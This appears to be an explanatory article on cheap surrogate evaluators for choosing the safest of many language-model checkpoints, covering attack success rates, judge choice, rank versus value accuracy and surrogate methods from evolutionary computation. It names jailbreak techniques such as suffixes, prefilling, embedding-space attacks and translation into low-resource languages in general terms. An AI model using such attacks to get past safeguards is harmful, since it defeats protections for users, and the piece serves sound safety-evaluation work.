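# Choosing the safest AI model with a cheap evaluator: accurate scores or only the right order?

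## What is a surrogate evaluator, and what does it replace?

In AI safety testing, a surrogate evaluator is a cheap substitute for an expensive safety evaluation. Developers use one when they have to choose among many versions of a model and cannot afford to run the expensive evaluation on all of them.

Training a language model produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model at different stages. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) adds a new version for each choice of data and settings, and merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, can add as many again. Suppose a team has forty of these candidates and wants to release the safest. It could run the best available safety evaluation on all forty and choose the one ranked safest, but this can take too long. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness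 Evaluation*, built such an evaluation from six automated attack methods, which together try 727 prompts for every harmful request. This takes an average of 29 minutes per request on one high-end processor, so testing a single model on 300 requests takes six days. Testing forty candidates would take about eight months.

So the team looks for something faster. The expensive test is called the full evaluation, and its replacement is called the surrogate.

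### The safety score

A full evaluation gives each candidate model a safety score. A common choice is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks counted as successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour. A lower rate indicates a safer model. Measuring it requires a list of harmful requests, a way of attacking (such as rewording the request or adding a suffix to it) and a judge that labels each response a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple filter that searches for certain phrases, or another language model.

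When the attacker gets several attempts at each request, the usual formula, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give it, is in essence

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt $t$, $K$ is the number of attempts, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The bracket contributes 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the result is a share of requests, not of responses. It rises with $K$ even if the model stays the same. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the rate is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety.

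The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that the response contained no stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model graded whether the response was specific and convincing.

This is why Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack from some stated population would succeed by the criterion people care about. A full evaluation can get this probability wrong, and a surrogate that copies the full evaluation perfectly will copy its errors too. Still, the full evaluation is the best information available to the team, so it serves as the standard for judging surrogates.

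### A cheaper test or a learned predictor

One kind of surrogate is a cheaper test that the team runs on the candidate itself. Beyer and colleagues tried three. Direct prompting sends the harmful requests unaltered and takes one response to each. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Embedding-space attacks change the numbers that the model converts its input into, rather than the words. A developer who has the model's weights can do this quickly, but an outside user cannot do it.

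The other kind is a predictor learned from models the team has already tested. The team records some features of those models, fits a statistical model that predicts their safety scores from the features, and applies it to new candidates without running the full evaluation.

Engineers made the same distinction long ago. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005), Jin calls the easier test "problem approximation" and the learned predictor "functional approximation", and explains both with the example of a turbine blade. The real test of a blade takes place in a wind tunnel. A computer simulation of the airflow can replace the tunnel, and the simulation can be simplified by neglecting viscosity or, under certain conditions, by calculating the flow in two dimensions instead of three. All of these still test the blade, whereas a functional approximation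 is a formula, fitted to earlier results, that predicts the blade's performance from its shape.

The two kinds fail in different ways. A cheaper test may measure something slightly different from the full evaluation. For example, a model that refuses every plain harmful request may still comply with a clever one. A learned predictor depends on the new candidate resembling the old ones, and it can't detect a fault that its features don't reflect. Many surrogates combine the two, using the results of a cheap test as features for a predictor.

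### Where the idea comes from

Most of the theory of surrogates comes from work on evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods loosely modelled on natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of designs and creates new ones by making small random changes (mutation) or by mixing two designs (crossover). It then gives each new design a score (fitness), selects the best as parents, and repeats the cycle. In a common form, written $(\mu, \lambda)$, $\mu$ parents produce $\lambda$ offspring, and the best $\mu$ offspring become the next parents. For example, a (3, 12) algorithm makes twelve designs per generation and keeps three.

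At twelve evaluations per generation, a hundred generations need 1,200 evaluations. Jin reports that a single three-dimensional airflow simulation took over ten hours on a high-performance computer, and at that rate 1,200 simulations in a row would take about sixteen months. *Kriging as a surrogate fitness landscape in evolutionary optimization*, a 2001 engineering paper, identifies the huge number of evaluations as the main barrier to the general use of these algorithms in engineering design.

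In *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* (1988), Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette studied how to divide a fixed amount of effort between evaluating each design carefully and evaluating more designs. Their analysis showed that less accurate evaluations make the search more efficient in some cases, contrary to the assumption that a better evaluation always makes a better search. They supported this with a case study on aligning digital images.

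By the time of Jin's survey, engineers were fitting many kinds of approximations to past results, including polynomials, neural networks and kriging, a statistical method of interpolation that also gives an error bar for each prediction. The main reason was cost, but approximations were also used in art and music because the evaluator there is a person, who gets tired.

Jin also warns in the survey that an algorithm that uses only the surrogate will very likely settle on a false optimum, a design that is best according to the surrogate but not according to the full evaluation. Engineers therefore use re-evaluation, which means running the full evaluation on some of the designs the surrogate has picked out. In 2021 Tong, Huang and colleagues described the resulting loop in *Surrogate Models in Evolutionary Single-Objective Optimization*. Engineers build a surrogate from designs with known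 true scores, use it to screen new designs, run the full evaluation on a selected few, add those results to the surrogate's data, and repeat.

### Choosing once and choosing repeatedly

Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, a team with forty finished checkpoints makes only one choice. The candidates exist before the team applies the surrogate, so the worst a bad surrogate can do is rank the wrong one first. If the team then re-evaluates, say, the top five, it has a fair chance of catching the mistake.

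Evolutionary selection is different because selecting with the surrogate determines which designs are available later. If the surrogate overrates some trait in the first generation, the designs with that trait become parents, and the trait becomes more common in the second. But repeated selection also provides chances to correct mistakes, which a one-shot choice without re-evaluation does not. Each batch of re-evaluated designs improves the surrogate's data, and a good design that drops out in one generation may have close relatives in the next.

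AI developers use both one-shot and evolutionary selection. Picking a checkpoint for release is a one-shot choice. Merging models, keeping the safest merges and merging those again is evolutionary selection. The two differ in selection pressure, which is how strongly the choice favours candidates with good surrogate scores. This pressure grows with the number of candidates and the number of rounds. Most results from engineering concern many rounds, so they may not apply to a single release decision.

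### Measuring agreement with the full evaluation

To compare surrogates, a team needs some candidates that have both a safety score and a surrogate score. Let $y_i$ be the safety score of candidate $i$, $s_i$ its surrogate score, and $n$ the number of candidates.

Mean squared error is the usual measure of how far off the values are, and Tong and colleagues describe it as the error that engineers most commonly minimise when they fit a surrogate:

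$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i)^2$$

It reaches zero only if every score is exactly right. Its square root gives a typical error in the original units, here percentage points.

Pearson correlation is more forgiving. With $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{s}$ for the two averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}}$$

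The Pearson correlation equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. A surrogate that always gives half the true attack success rate therefore has a perfect Pearson correlation but a poor mean squared error.

Rank correlations discard the values and keep only the order. Spearman's version starts from $d_i$, the difference between candidate $i$'s position in the two rankings. When there are no ties,

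$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Because $d_i$ is squared, one candidate far out of place lowers the rank correlation more than several candidates one step out of place. Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, list this rank correlation and a correlation of fitness values as separate ways to grade a surrogate, along with approximation error and measures of whether it selects the right designs.

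The simplest measure of order works pair by pair. Among $n$ candidates there are $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so forty candidates make 780. A pair is concordant if the surrogate and the full evaluation agree on which of the two is safer, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, pairwise accuracy and Kendall's rank correlation are

$$A = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C-D}{N}$$

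These are really one measure on two scales, as Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, show in a short derivation. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so $D = N - C$, and

$$\tau = \frac{C-(N-C)}{N} = \frac{2C}{N} - 1 = 2A - 1$$

A surrogate that orders pairs by coin flip has an expected pairwise accuracy of 0.5 and an expected Kendall value of 0. A Kendall value of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the right order, not 80%.

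Ties spoil the identity, and safety scores do tie, most often when several robust models all show zero failures on a short test. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The usual repair is a variant called tau-b, which *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses to compare rankings of models:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

$T_x$ and $T_y$ count the pairs that tie only in one ranking or only in the other.

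The invented example below shows how much these measures can differ. It gives five candidates' attack success rates under the full evaluation and under two surrogates.

| Candidate | Full evaluation | Surrogate P | Surrogate Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 13% | 1% |
| B | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| C | 30% | 31% | 3% |
| D | 45% | 44% | 4% |
| E | 70% | 69% | 30% |

Surrogate P is off by about 2 points on a typical candidate, and its Pearson correlation is above 0.99. But it ranks A and B in the wrong order, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.9, its Kendall value 0.8 and its Spearman value 0.9. Surrogate Q is off by about 29 points and has a Pearson correlation of 0.87, but it ranks all the candidates correctly, so all three order measures equal 1. A team that picks the lowest score would correctly choose A using surrogate Q, but would choose B using surrogate P. However, the team would also conclude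 from surrogate Q that A complies with one harmful request in a hundred, when the rate in the full evaluation is one in ten.

### Accurate values or the right order

Heineman and colleagues evaluate these two jobs separately in their work on language models. They use pairwise accuracy to measure whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as large models do, and relative error to measure how closely small models can predict a large model's actual score. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also matches the measure to the purpose, with rank correlation where order matters, agreement on the top few where the aim is to find the best models, and Pearson correlation where magnitudes matter.

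In engineering, the two jobs led to two kinds of surrogate. Tong and colleagues distinguish "absolute fitness models", which predict a design's score, from "relative fitness models", which predict only its rank or whether it beats some reference design. Jin, in an earlier survey, listed accuracy among the most important factors in choosing an approximation, but added that a false optimum does more harm than somewhat lower accuracy.

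A safety evaluator has accurate values if $s_i$ is close to $y_i$ for every candidate. It gets the order right, or is order-preserving, if $s_i < s_j$ whenever $y_i < y_j$, whatever the scores are. A surrogate with perfect values would also get the order right, but no cheap surrogate has perfect values, and a team with a limited budget may have to choose between one like surrogate P and one like surrogate Q.

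## Why can a surrogate with wrong scores still pick the right model?

To find the safest of forty candidates, a team only has to compare their surrogate scores and pick the model with the lowest. The choice is the same whether the two lowest scores are 3% and 4% or 3% and 40%. So an error in the scores does harm only if it changes the result of a comparison, and many errors, even very large ones, leave every comparison unchanged.

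### The invariance argument

A function $g$ is strictly increasing if $a < b$ always implies $g(a) < g(b)$. Halving every score, adding ten points to each, and taking the fourth root of each are all strictly increasing transformations. Rounding to the nearest ten points isn't, because it rounds both 11% and 14% to 10%.

Suppose a selection rule uses the scores only to check whether $s_i < s_j$ for two candidates $i$ and $j$. If we replace every score $s_i$ with $g(s_i)$, then by the definition of $g$ the lower score stays lower and equal scores stay equal. Every comparison therefore has the same result, and the rule makes the same choice, a property engineers call invariance.

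The argument also covers repeated selection. In the first generation of an evolutionary algorithm, the rule picks the same parents from the transformed scores as from the original ones. If the algorithm also draws the same random numbers, those parents produce the same offspring, and the offspring rank in the same order under both sets of scores. The same reasoning applies to every later generation.

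A surrogate that preserves order amounts to a strictly increasing transformation of the full evaluation. Suppose no two candidates tie, and plot each one as a dot, with its safety score on the horizontal axis and its surrogate score on the vertical axis. If the surrogate has the order right, a line joining the dots from left to right always rises, and that line is $g$. The team can then select by the surrogate and get the same result as with the full evaluation, without knowing what $g$ is.

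This argument requires $g$ to be the same for every candidate. If a judge misses half of the successful attacks on every candidate, all the measured attack success rates fall by half and the order stays the same. But if it misses half of them for only one candidate, perhaps because that model adds disclaimers to its harmful answers, that candidate's measured rate might fall from 8% to 4%, which would move it ahead of a model whose true rate is 5%.

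The argument applies to rules that use only the order of the scores, such as picking the model with the lowest score, keeping the best five, or running a tournament of pairwise comparisons. It doesn't apply to a rule such as "release a model only if it scores below 5%", which depends on the score itself.

### How much error the order can absorb

Let $e_i = s_i - y_i$ be the surrogate's error on candidate $i$, and suppose candidate $i$ is truly safer than candidate $j$, so that $y_i < y_j$. The surrogate ranks this pair correctly when $y_i + e_i < y_j + e_j$, or

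$$e_i - e_j < y_j - y_i$$

A surrogate's errors can change the order of two models only if the errors differ. If it scores both candidates 20 points too low, the difference between the errors is zero and the order stays correct.

A team that doesn't know how the errors of different candidates are related can still use a cruder condition. The surrogate ranks all the candidates correctly if every error is smaller in size than $\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the smallest gap between any two true scores. For any two candidates, the worst case is that the surrogate scores the safer one almost $\delta/2$ too high and the other almost $\delta/2$ too low. The errors then differ by less than $\delta$, which is no more than the true gap, so the pair stays in order.

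If a surrogate's errors are small enough, it ranks the models in the right order, and the right order gives the right winner and the right top set of any size, such as the best two or the best five. But six invented candidates show that a surrogate can get the order right despite large errors, and can get the winner and a top set right even when the full order is wrong.

| Candidate | True attack success rate | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 |
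|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.2% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| C | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| D | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| E | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| F | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The smallest gap is the 3 points between A and B, so the half-gap condition requires every error to be below 1.5 points. Surrogate 1 fails this for all six candidates. Its root mean squared error is about 13.6 points, and it is 22 points too low on E. But it still ranks them all correctly, because its errors on any two candidates differ by less than their true rates do. For example, its errors on A and B are −1.8 and −4.5, which differ by 2.7 points, just under the 3-point gap.

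Surrogate 2 has a root mean squared error of about 1.7 points and scores four of the six candidates exactly right. Its errors on A and B are 4 and −1, a difference of 5 points, so it ranks B first.

Surrogate 2 ranks the wrong model first but has the right top two, so re-evaluating those two models would show that A is safer. A surrogate can also have the right winner but the wrong top two. For example, if it gave A its true 2% but gave B 20%, C would take B's place.

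A less demanding goal also allows larger errors. The surrogate is sure to pick the best candidate if every error is below half the gap between that candidate and the runner-up. To pick the right top three, it only needs errors below half the gap between third and fourth place. That gap is 5 points here, so errors below 2.5 points don't change which candidates are in the top three.

With many candidates, the half-gap condition is nearly useless as a practical test. Forty models spread evenly over 20 points are about half a point apart, so every error would have to stay below a quarter of a point, and no cheap test is that accurate. A surrogate that orders forty such models well probably does so because its errors, however large, are similar for neighbouring candidates.

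Mixing surrogate scores with true scores can put the wrong model first. Suppose the team re-evaluates the two candidates that Surrogate 1 ranks best and replaces their scores with the true ones, 2% for A and 5% for B. Candidate C still has its surrogate score of 1%. If the team sorts the whole list again, C comes first, although the surrogate's order was perfect and the new scores are correct. The team should compare the re-evaluated candidates only with one another. Tong and colleagues describe engineering algorithms that select from a mixture of predicted and exact scores, where the scale of the predictions also affects the result.

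### A real case of good order and bad values

Something close to the two invented surrogates appears in real data. Li, Xiang and Tan (2019), in *Which Surrogate Works for Empirical Performance Modelling?*, ran a search algorithm with 5,940 settings on twenty test problems, each in versions with 2, 10 and 30 variables. They then fitted four kinds of statistical model to predict how well the algorithm would do with settings left out of the fitting.

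On the two-variable Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem shaped like a curved valley, a radial basis function network had the smallest root mean squared error of the four models (451) but the lowest Spearman correlation (0.72). Support vector regression had the largest error (644) but a Spearman correlation of 0.94, so it was much better than the network for choosing between settings.

This case was unusually clear, though. Across all the problems, Gaussian processes and random forests predicted values best, and they were usually also the best at ordering. On one thirty-variable problem, support vector regression had a Spearman correlation of only 0.18. So a surrogate can predict values badly and still order the candidates well, but a team shouldn't expect this without checking.

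### From approximate ranking to learning from order

In *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates* (2010), Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag credited Runarsson with first recognising that evolutionary algorithms need an accurate ranking but not accurate scores. Runarsson made the point in *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization by Approximate Ranking and Surrogate Models* (2004).

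Runarsson's surrogate still predicted scores, using a weighted average over the most similar designs with known scores. Runarsson added a new test of whether the surrogate was good enough, called approximate ranking. The algorithm ranks the designs by surrogate and runs the true evaluation on the most promising ones until the ranking of the best designs stops changing, however far off the predicted scores are. Runarsson reported large savings on test functions, but Loshchilov and colleagues thought the surrogate was probably too simple to compete with the best algorithms.

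Two later algorithms adopted versions of the stopping rule. The earlier one, lmm-CMA, stops only when the rank of every new design is stable. The later one, nlmm-CMA, stops once the set of the best $\mu$ designs is stable, even if their order within the set still changes. Loshchilov and colleagues report that this relaxation made the algorithm faster on most test functions. The next generation descends from the best $\mu$ designs, so a stable ranking of every design was unnecessary.

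Runarsson (2006), in *Ordinal Regression in Evolutionary Computation*, trained the surrogate on ranks alone. The gains were small and shrank quickly as the number of design variables grew.

Loshchilov and colleagues wanted to fix this for CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), one of the strongest evolutionary algorithms. CMA-ES draws new designs from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, and stretches it in the directions where good designs lie. It uses only the ranks, so it is invariant to changes in the scores that preserve their order. A surrogate fitted to the scores removes this invariance. For example, replacing every score with its fourth root changes the shape of the fitted curve, which may then put untested designs in a different order. To keep the invariance, the surrogate must also be fitted using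 only the ranks.

### How a ranking support vector machine works

The method that Runarsson and then Loshchilov and colleagues used is the ranking support vector machine. It starts from $N$ designs with known true scores and sorts them from best to worst as $x_1, \dots, x_N$. It then discards the scores and looks for a function $F$ that increases along the list. In a form where lower is better, the problem is to minimise

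$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} C_i\,\xi_i$$

subject to

$$F(x_{i+1}) - F(x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $F(x)$ is a weighted sum of features of the design, and $w$ contains the weights. The constraint requires each design to score at least 1 lower than the next design on the list. If a pair violates this constraint, $\xi_i$ measures the shortfall and $C_i$ is the penalty per unit of shortfall. The term with $w$ penalizes large weights, so that $F$ changes smoothly between the training designs.

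The method only needs constraints on neighbours in the list, because if each design ranks above the next, it also ranks above all those further down. Forty designs therefore need 39 constraints instead of 780. Loshchilov and colleagues also made $C_i$ much larger near the top of the list, so that $F$ would be more likely to misplace two bad designs than two good ones.

The solution has the form

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \alpha_i\,\bigl[K(x_{i+1}, x) - K(x_i, x)\bigr]$$

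where the $\alpha_i$ are non-negative numbers found in the fitting, and $K$, the kernel, measures how similar two designs are. A new design that resembles the better of two neighbours more than the worse one gets a lower score. Everything depends on a sensible measure of similarity, and this had been the weak point of Runarsson's version. The remedy was to borrow the measure from CMA-ES itself, whose stretched cloud already shows which differences between designs matter and which hardly do.

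The six candidates in the table would give this method five constraints: A before B, B before C, and so on. If their true attack success rates were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6%, the constraints would be the same, and so would $F$. The method is therefore invariant to changes in the rates that preserve their order. The output of $F$ also has no units, so a team couldn't read an attack success rate from it.

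### The tests of 2010

In each generation, the new algorithm, ACM-ES, drew 500 trial designs and ranked them with $F$. It took offspring mostly from near the top of the ranking, with some from further down for variety. It ran the true evaluation on roughly a third as many designs as plain CMA-ES. Loshchilov and colleagues tested it on seven mathematical functions, most with between 2 and 40 variables, and ran it 20 times in each setting.

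The surrogate worked well on six of the seven functions. With eight variables, plain CMA-ES needed 2.6 to 4.3 times as many evaluations to reach the target as CMA-ES with the surrogate, and with forty variables it needed 1.6 to 3.3 times as many.

Two of the functions, Schwefel's function (a sum of squares) and its fourth root, provided a direct test of the invariance. They rank all points in the same order but have very different values. With the stopping target adjusted to match, ACM-ES produced almost identical results on the two, as expected from the argument.

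The main results use a target of $10^{-10}$ for both functions. This target is much harder to reach on the fourth root, because Schwefel's function itself must then fall to $10^{-40}$. All methods therefore need more evaluations on the fourth root, so the useful comparison is with plain CMA-ES on the same function. With four variables, the average numbers of evaluations were as follows, where the value-based figures are the better of the published results for lmm-CMA and nlmm-CMA, which fit quadratic formulas to the scores.

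| Method | Schwefel | Fourth root of Schwefel |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES without a surrogate | 879 | 2,847 |
| Surrogate trained on order | 289 (3.0 times faster) | 783 (3.6 times faster) |
| Surrogate trained on values | 145 (6.0 times faster) | 971 (2.9 times faster) |

Taking the fourth root halved the value-based surrogate's advantage but did not reduce the order-based surrogate's. In the first column, however, Schwefel's function is exactly quadratic, and a quadratic formula fitted to its values needed half as many evaluations as the method that used only the order. With sixteen variables, it needed less than a third as many. The values are therefore useful when the form of a value-based surrogate suits the problem.

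The seventh function, Rastrigin, has many local dips, like an egg carton. With five variables, ACM-ES reached the target in only 30% of runs, compared with 75% for plain CMA-ES, and it needed almost twice as many evaluations. Loshchilov and colleagues explain that ACM-ES made the search settle in a local dip faster. The invariance argument doesn't rule this out, because it only covers a surrogate that has the order right, and training on order doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will order new designs correctly.

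The remedy came two years later. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, had the algorithm check each surrogate on freshly evaluated designs and count the share of pairs in the wrong order, $\mathrm{Err}$. The number of generations that may pass before the next true evaluation is then

$$\hat{n} = \left\lfloor \frac{\tau - \mathrm{Err}}{\tau}\, n_{\max} \right\rfloor$$

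where $\tau$ is the error at which the surrogate becomes worthless and $n_{\max}$ is the longest permitted stretch. With $\tau = 0.4$ and $n_{\max} = 20$, for example, a surrogate that misorders 10% of pairs would run for 15 generations. On some problems the best number was zero, because any use of the surrogate misled the search.

Engineers are still developing methods that use only order. *A Comparison-Relationship-Surrogate Evolutionary Algorithm for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) trains a neural network to predict which of two designs is better on each objective, then rebuilds the ranking from its predictions. *Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value* (2026) applies ranks to nested problems, where judging one design requires solving a second optimisation problem. It solves some nested problems that earlier methods could not.

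### What the ranks leave out

Ranks leave out the size of the gaps between candidates, which can help predict the order of candidates that nobody has tested. Suppose three checkpoints of a model, saved at equal intervals, have attack success rates of 30%, 10% and 9%. The values show that the improvement has almost stopped. A parabola through the three points predicts that the fourth checkpoint will be worse, at 27%, though the rate could just as well level off at 9%. With the ranks alone, someone would see only that each checkpoint is better than the last, and would naturally guess that the fourth will be better still.

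Values also help an algorithm that searches over many rounds. *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers, 2025) cites a general proof that no algorithm using only ranks can converge faster than linearly, so its distance to the best design shrinks by at most a constant factor each round. Algorithms that use values can estimate how the function curves and shrink the distance by a growing factor as they get close. Glasmachers built a hybrid that does this and confirmed that it converges faster on smooth problems. The limit doesn't affect a team that chooses once among finished models, but it may matter to a team that evolves new merges over many generations.

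Tong and colleagues compared the two kinds of surrogate most directly. They put four surrogates into the same genetic algorithm, which selects 40 designs from 40 parents and 40 offspring. Two predicted values: a radial basis function model, which fits a smooth surface to known scores, and a nearest-neighbour average. A ranking support vector machine predicted order, and a classifier predicted only whether a design would beat its parent. They tested each version of the algorithm on six functions with 10 and with 20 variables, running it 25 times in each setting.

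Tong and colleagues recorded what share of the 40 designs selected with the surrogate would also have been selected with the true scores. Random selection would give about 50%. They then ranked the algorithms by the quality of their final designs, with 1 as the best. The average ranks below are for the version that uses the surrogate to screen offspring before their true evaluation.

| Surrogate | Predicts | Correct survivors | Average place |
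|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis functions | Value | 80–95% | 1.42 |
| Nearest neighbours | Value | 60–95% | 2.83 |
| Ranking support vector machine | Order | 55–94% | 3.58 |
| Classifier | Better or worse than parent | 46–61% | 5.83 |
| None | – | – | 5.17 |

The surrogates that predicted values were better at selection than those that predicted ranks, even though selection needs only the order. Tong and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their explanation resembles the half-gap condition. A surrogate that predicts values can be somewhat wrong about every design and still order them correctly, whereas any error in a predicted rank is an error in the order.

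That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. It tested only one or two models of each approach, and these differed in much more than what they predicted. The ranking support vector machine ran with standard settings, without the similarity measure borrowed from CMA-ES that had made it competitive in 2010. Even so, it chose survivors better than any other model on one of the six functions, in both sizes, and Tong and colleagues judged that overall it chose them about as accurately as the nearest-neighbour model. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice between values and ranks.

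A developer choosing among candidate models needs only their order. A developer with a set of fully tested models can still fit the predictor to their measured attack success rates. Discarding those rates before fitting makes sense mainly when their scale is unreliable, for instance when different judges produced them.

A team can also use both ranks and scores. Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES*, replaced each known score with its rank and fitted a simple formula, with linear and quadratic terms, to the ranks. This beat plain CMA-ES with a few exceptions, but did worse than lq-CMA-ES, an existing algorithm that fits the same kind of formula to the scores. They then ran two surrogates together, one fitted to ranks and one to scores. The combination is no longer strictly invariant, since transforming the scores changes the surrogate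 fitted to them. But it was more robust, and on problems with transformed scores it matched or beat lq-CMA-ES.

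## How is a surrogate's ability to select measured?

Mean squared error, the obvious measure of a surrogate's accuracy, can depend mostly on candidates that nobody would choose. Of the six invented candidates, E and F had by far the highest attack success rates, and they account for 79% of Surrogate 1's squared error. Better predictions for these two would greatly reduce the error, but the team would still release the same model.

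Mean squared error also has no baseline for selection. If a surrogate is off by 13 points on a typical candidate, the team can't tell from that number whether the surrogate does better than random selection. Ulmer, Streichert and Zell raised this objection in *Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance* (2004) and used a measure that has such a baseline. They adapted it from measures that Jin, Hüsken and Sendhoff proposed a year earlier.

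### Grading the selection itself

Suppose the surrogate has to keep $\mu$ of $\lambda$ candidates. It selects a candidate correctly if the full evaluation would also have kept it. The candidate that is truly $i$-th best earns $\lambda - i$ points if the surrogate selects it correctly and nothing otherwise. The quality $Q$ is the total. A perfect selection earns

$$Q_{\max} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu}(\lambda - i) = \mu\lambda - \frac{\mu(\mu+1)}{2}$$

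A random selection keeps each of the best $\mu$ candidates with probability $\mu/\lambda$, so on average it gets $\mu^2/\lambda$ of them right. Their average grade is $(2\lambda-\mu-1)/2$, which gives

$$\langle Q_{\text{rand}}\rangle = \frac{\mu^2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{2\lambda-\mu-1}{2}$$

This equals $Q_{\max}$ multiplied by $\mu/\lambda$.

Surrogate 2 ranked B above A but ordered the other four candidates correctly. If the team keeps two of the six, A scores 5 points and B scores 4, so $Q$ is 9, the maximum. Random selection would average 3. If the team keeps only one, it keeps B, which isn't the true best, so $Q$ is 0 out of a possible 5.

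When $\lambda$ is large, the grades hardly differ. If a team keeps five of forty candidates, the safest earns 39 points and the fifth safest 35, so missing the safest loses only slightly more points than missing the fifth. $Q$ is then close to a count of correct selections.

### Raising and lowering reliance during a run

Ulmer and colleagues used $Q$ to control an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, 5 parents produced a pool of trial designs, and the surrogate chose the 35 most promising for true evaluation. The best 5 of those became the next parents. The pool size, $\lambda_{\text{Pre}}$, determines how much the algorithm relies on the surrogate. With a pool of 35, the surrogate has no influence, and with a pool of 350, it discards 90% of the designs.

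After each generation, the algorithm checked which 5 of the 35 evaluated designs the surrogate would have picked. The maximum $Q$ is then 160, and random selection averages about 23. If $Q$ was above the random level, the pool grew by

$$\frac{Q - \langle Q_{\text{rand}}\rangle}{Q_{\max} - \langle Q_{\text{rand}}\rangle}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed step size. If $Q$ was below it, the pool shrank by $\delta$ times the shortfall as a fraction of $\langle Q_{\text{rand}}\rangle$. (The paper prints $Q_{\max} - Q$ as the first numerator, but this looks like a misprint, because a perfect surrogate would then earn no increase. Jin and Rasheed use the numerator given here.)

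Ulmer and colleagues compared this algorithm with a version that had a fixed pool of 70 and one that had no surrogate, on four ten-variable test functions, averaging 100 runs of each. It clearly beat the fixed-pool version on the two easiest functions but was only slightly better on Rosenbrock's function, which has a curved valley. Its pool kept growing there too, so good selection within each generation didn't guarantee a much faster search.

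They then added random noise to every true evaluation. Early in a run, the scores were large and the noise hardly mattered, so the pool grew as before. Near the optimum, the scores were small and the noise obscured the differences between designs, so the pool shrank. In another test, they added noise only between evaluations 1,000 and 2,000 and between 3,000 and 4,000. The pool shrank when the noise started and grew again when it stopped, and the controlled version converged faster than both others.

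Because the noise was in the true evaluations, $Q$ could fall either because the surrogate was ordering the designs worse or because the "true" order had become partly random. A safety team with a noisy full evaluation couldn't distinguish these causes from $Q$ alone.

The method also can't detect good designs that the surrogate wrongly rejects. Only the designs that the surrogate approves receive a true evaluation, so a wrongly rejected design can't lower $Q$. Ulmer and colleagues assume that the surrogate's quality on the 35 approved designs reflects its quality on the whole pool. Similarly, a team that re-evaluates only the five models the surrogate ranks highest won't discover that the safest model was in thirtieth place. To find such errors, the team would have to run the full evaluation on some of the rejected models too, preferably chosen at random.

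### What a correlation over the whole list hides

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations weight mistakes at the top and bottom of a ranking equally. Suppose a surrogate ranks forty models perfectly, except that it puts the safest one tenth. Its Kendall correlation is 0.98 and its Spearman correlation is 0.99, but a team that re-evaluates only the top five will never test the safest model. If the surrogate had instead put the least safe model thirty-first, both correlations would be the same, but the team would still test the safest model.

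A surrogate can also have a low Kendall correlation and still choose the top five models perfectly. One that ranks the five safest of forty models correctly and orders the other thirty-five at random has an average correlation of only 0.24. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes real rankings that have almost the same top items but quite a low Kendall correlation.

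Researchers who evaluate search engines have therefore developed correlations that give more weight to the top of the list. One is AP correlation, introduced by Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson. For each item after the first in the surrogate's list, it calculates the share of the items listed above that item that truly belong above it. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Another is rank-biased overlap, which lets the user set how quickly the weight decreases down the list. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), which tests inexpensive ways of ranking search systems, sets it so that the top 10% of systems get 75% of the weight.

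*Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) points out that many weighted correlations don't average zero for random rankings, so a positive value may be no better than chance.

### Top-k overlap and regret

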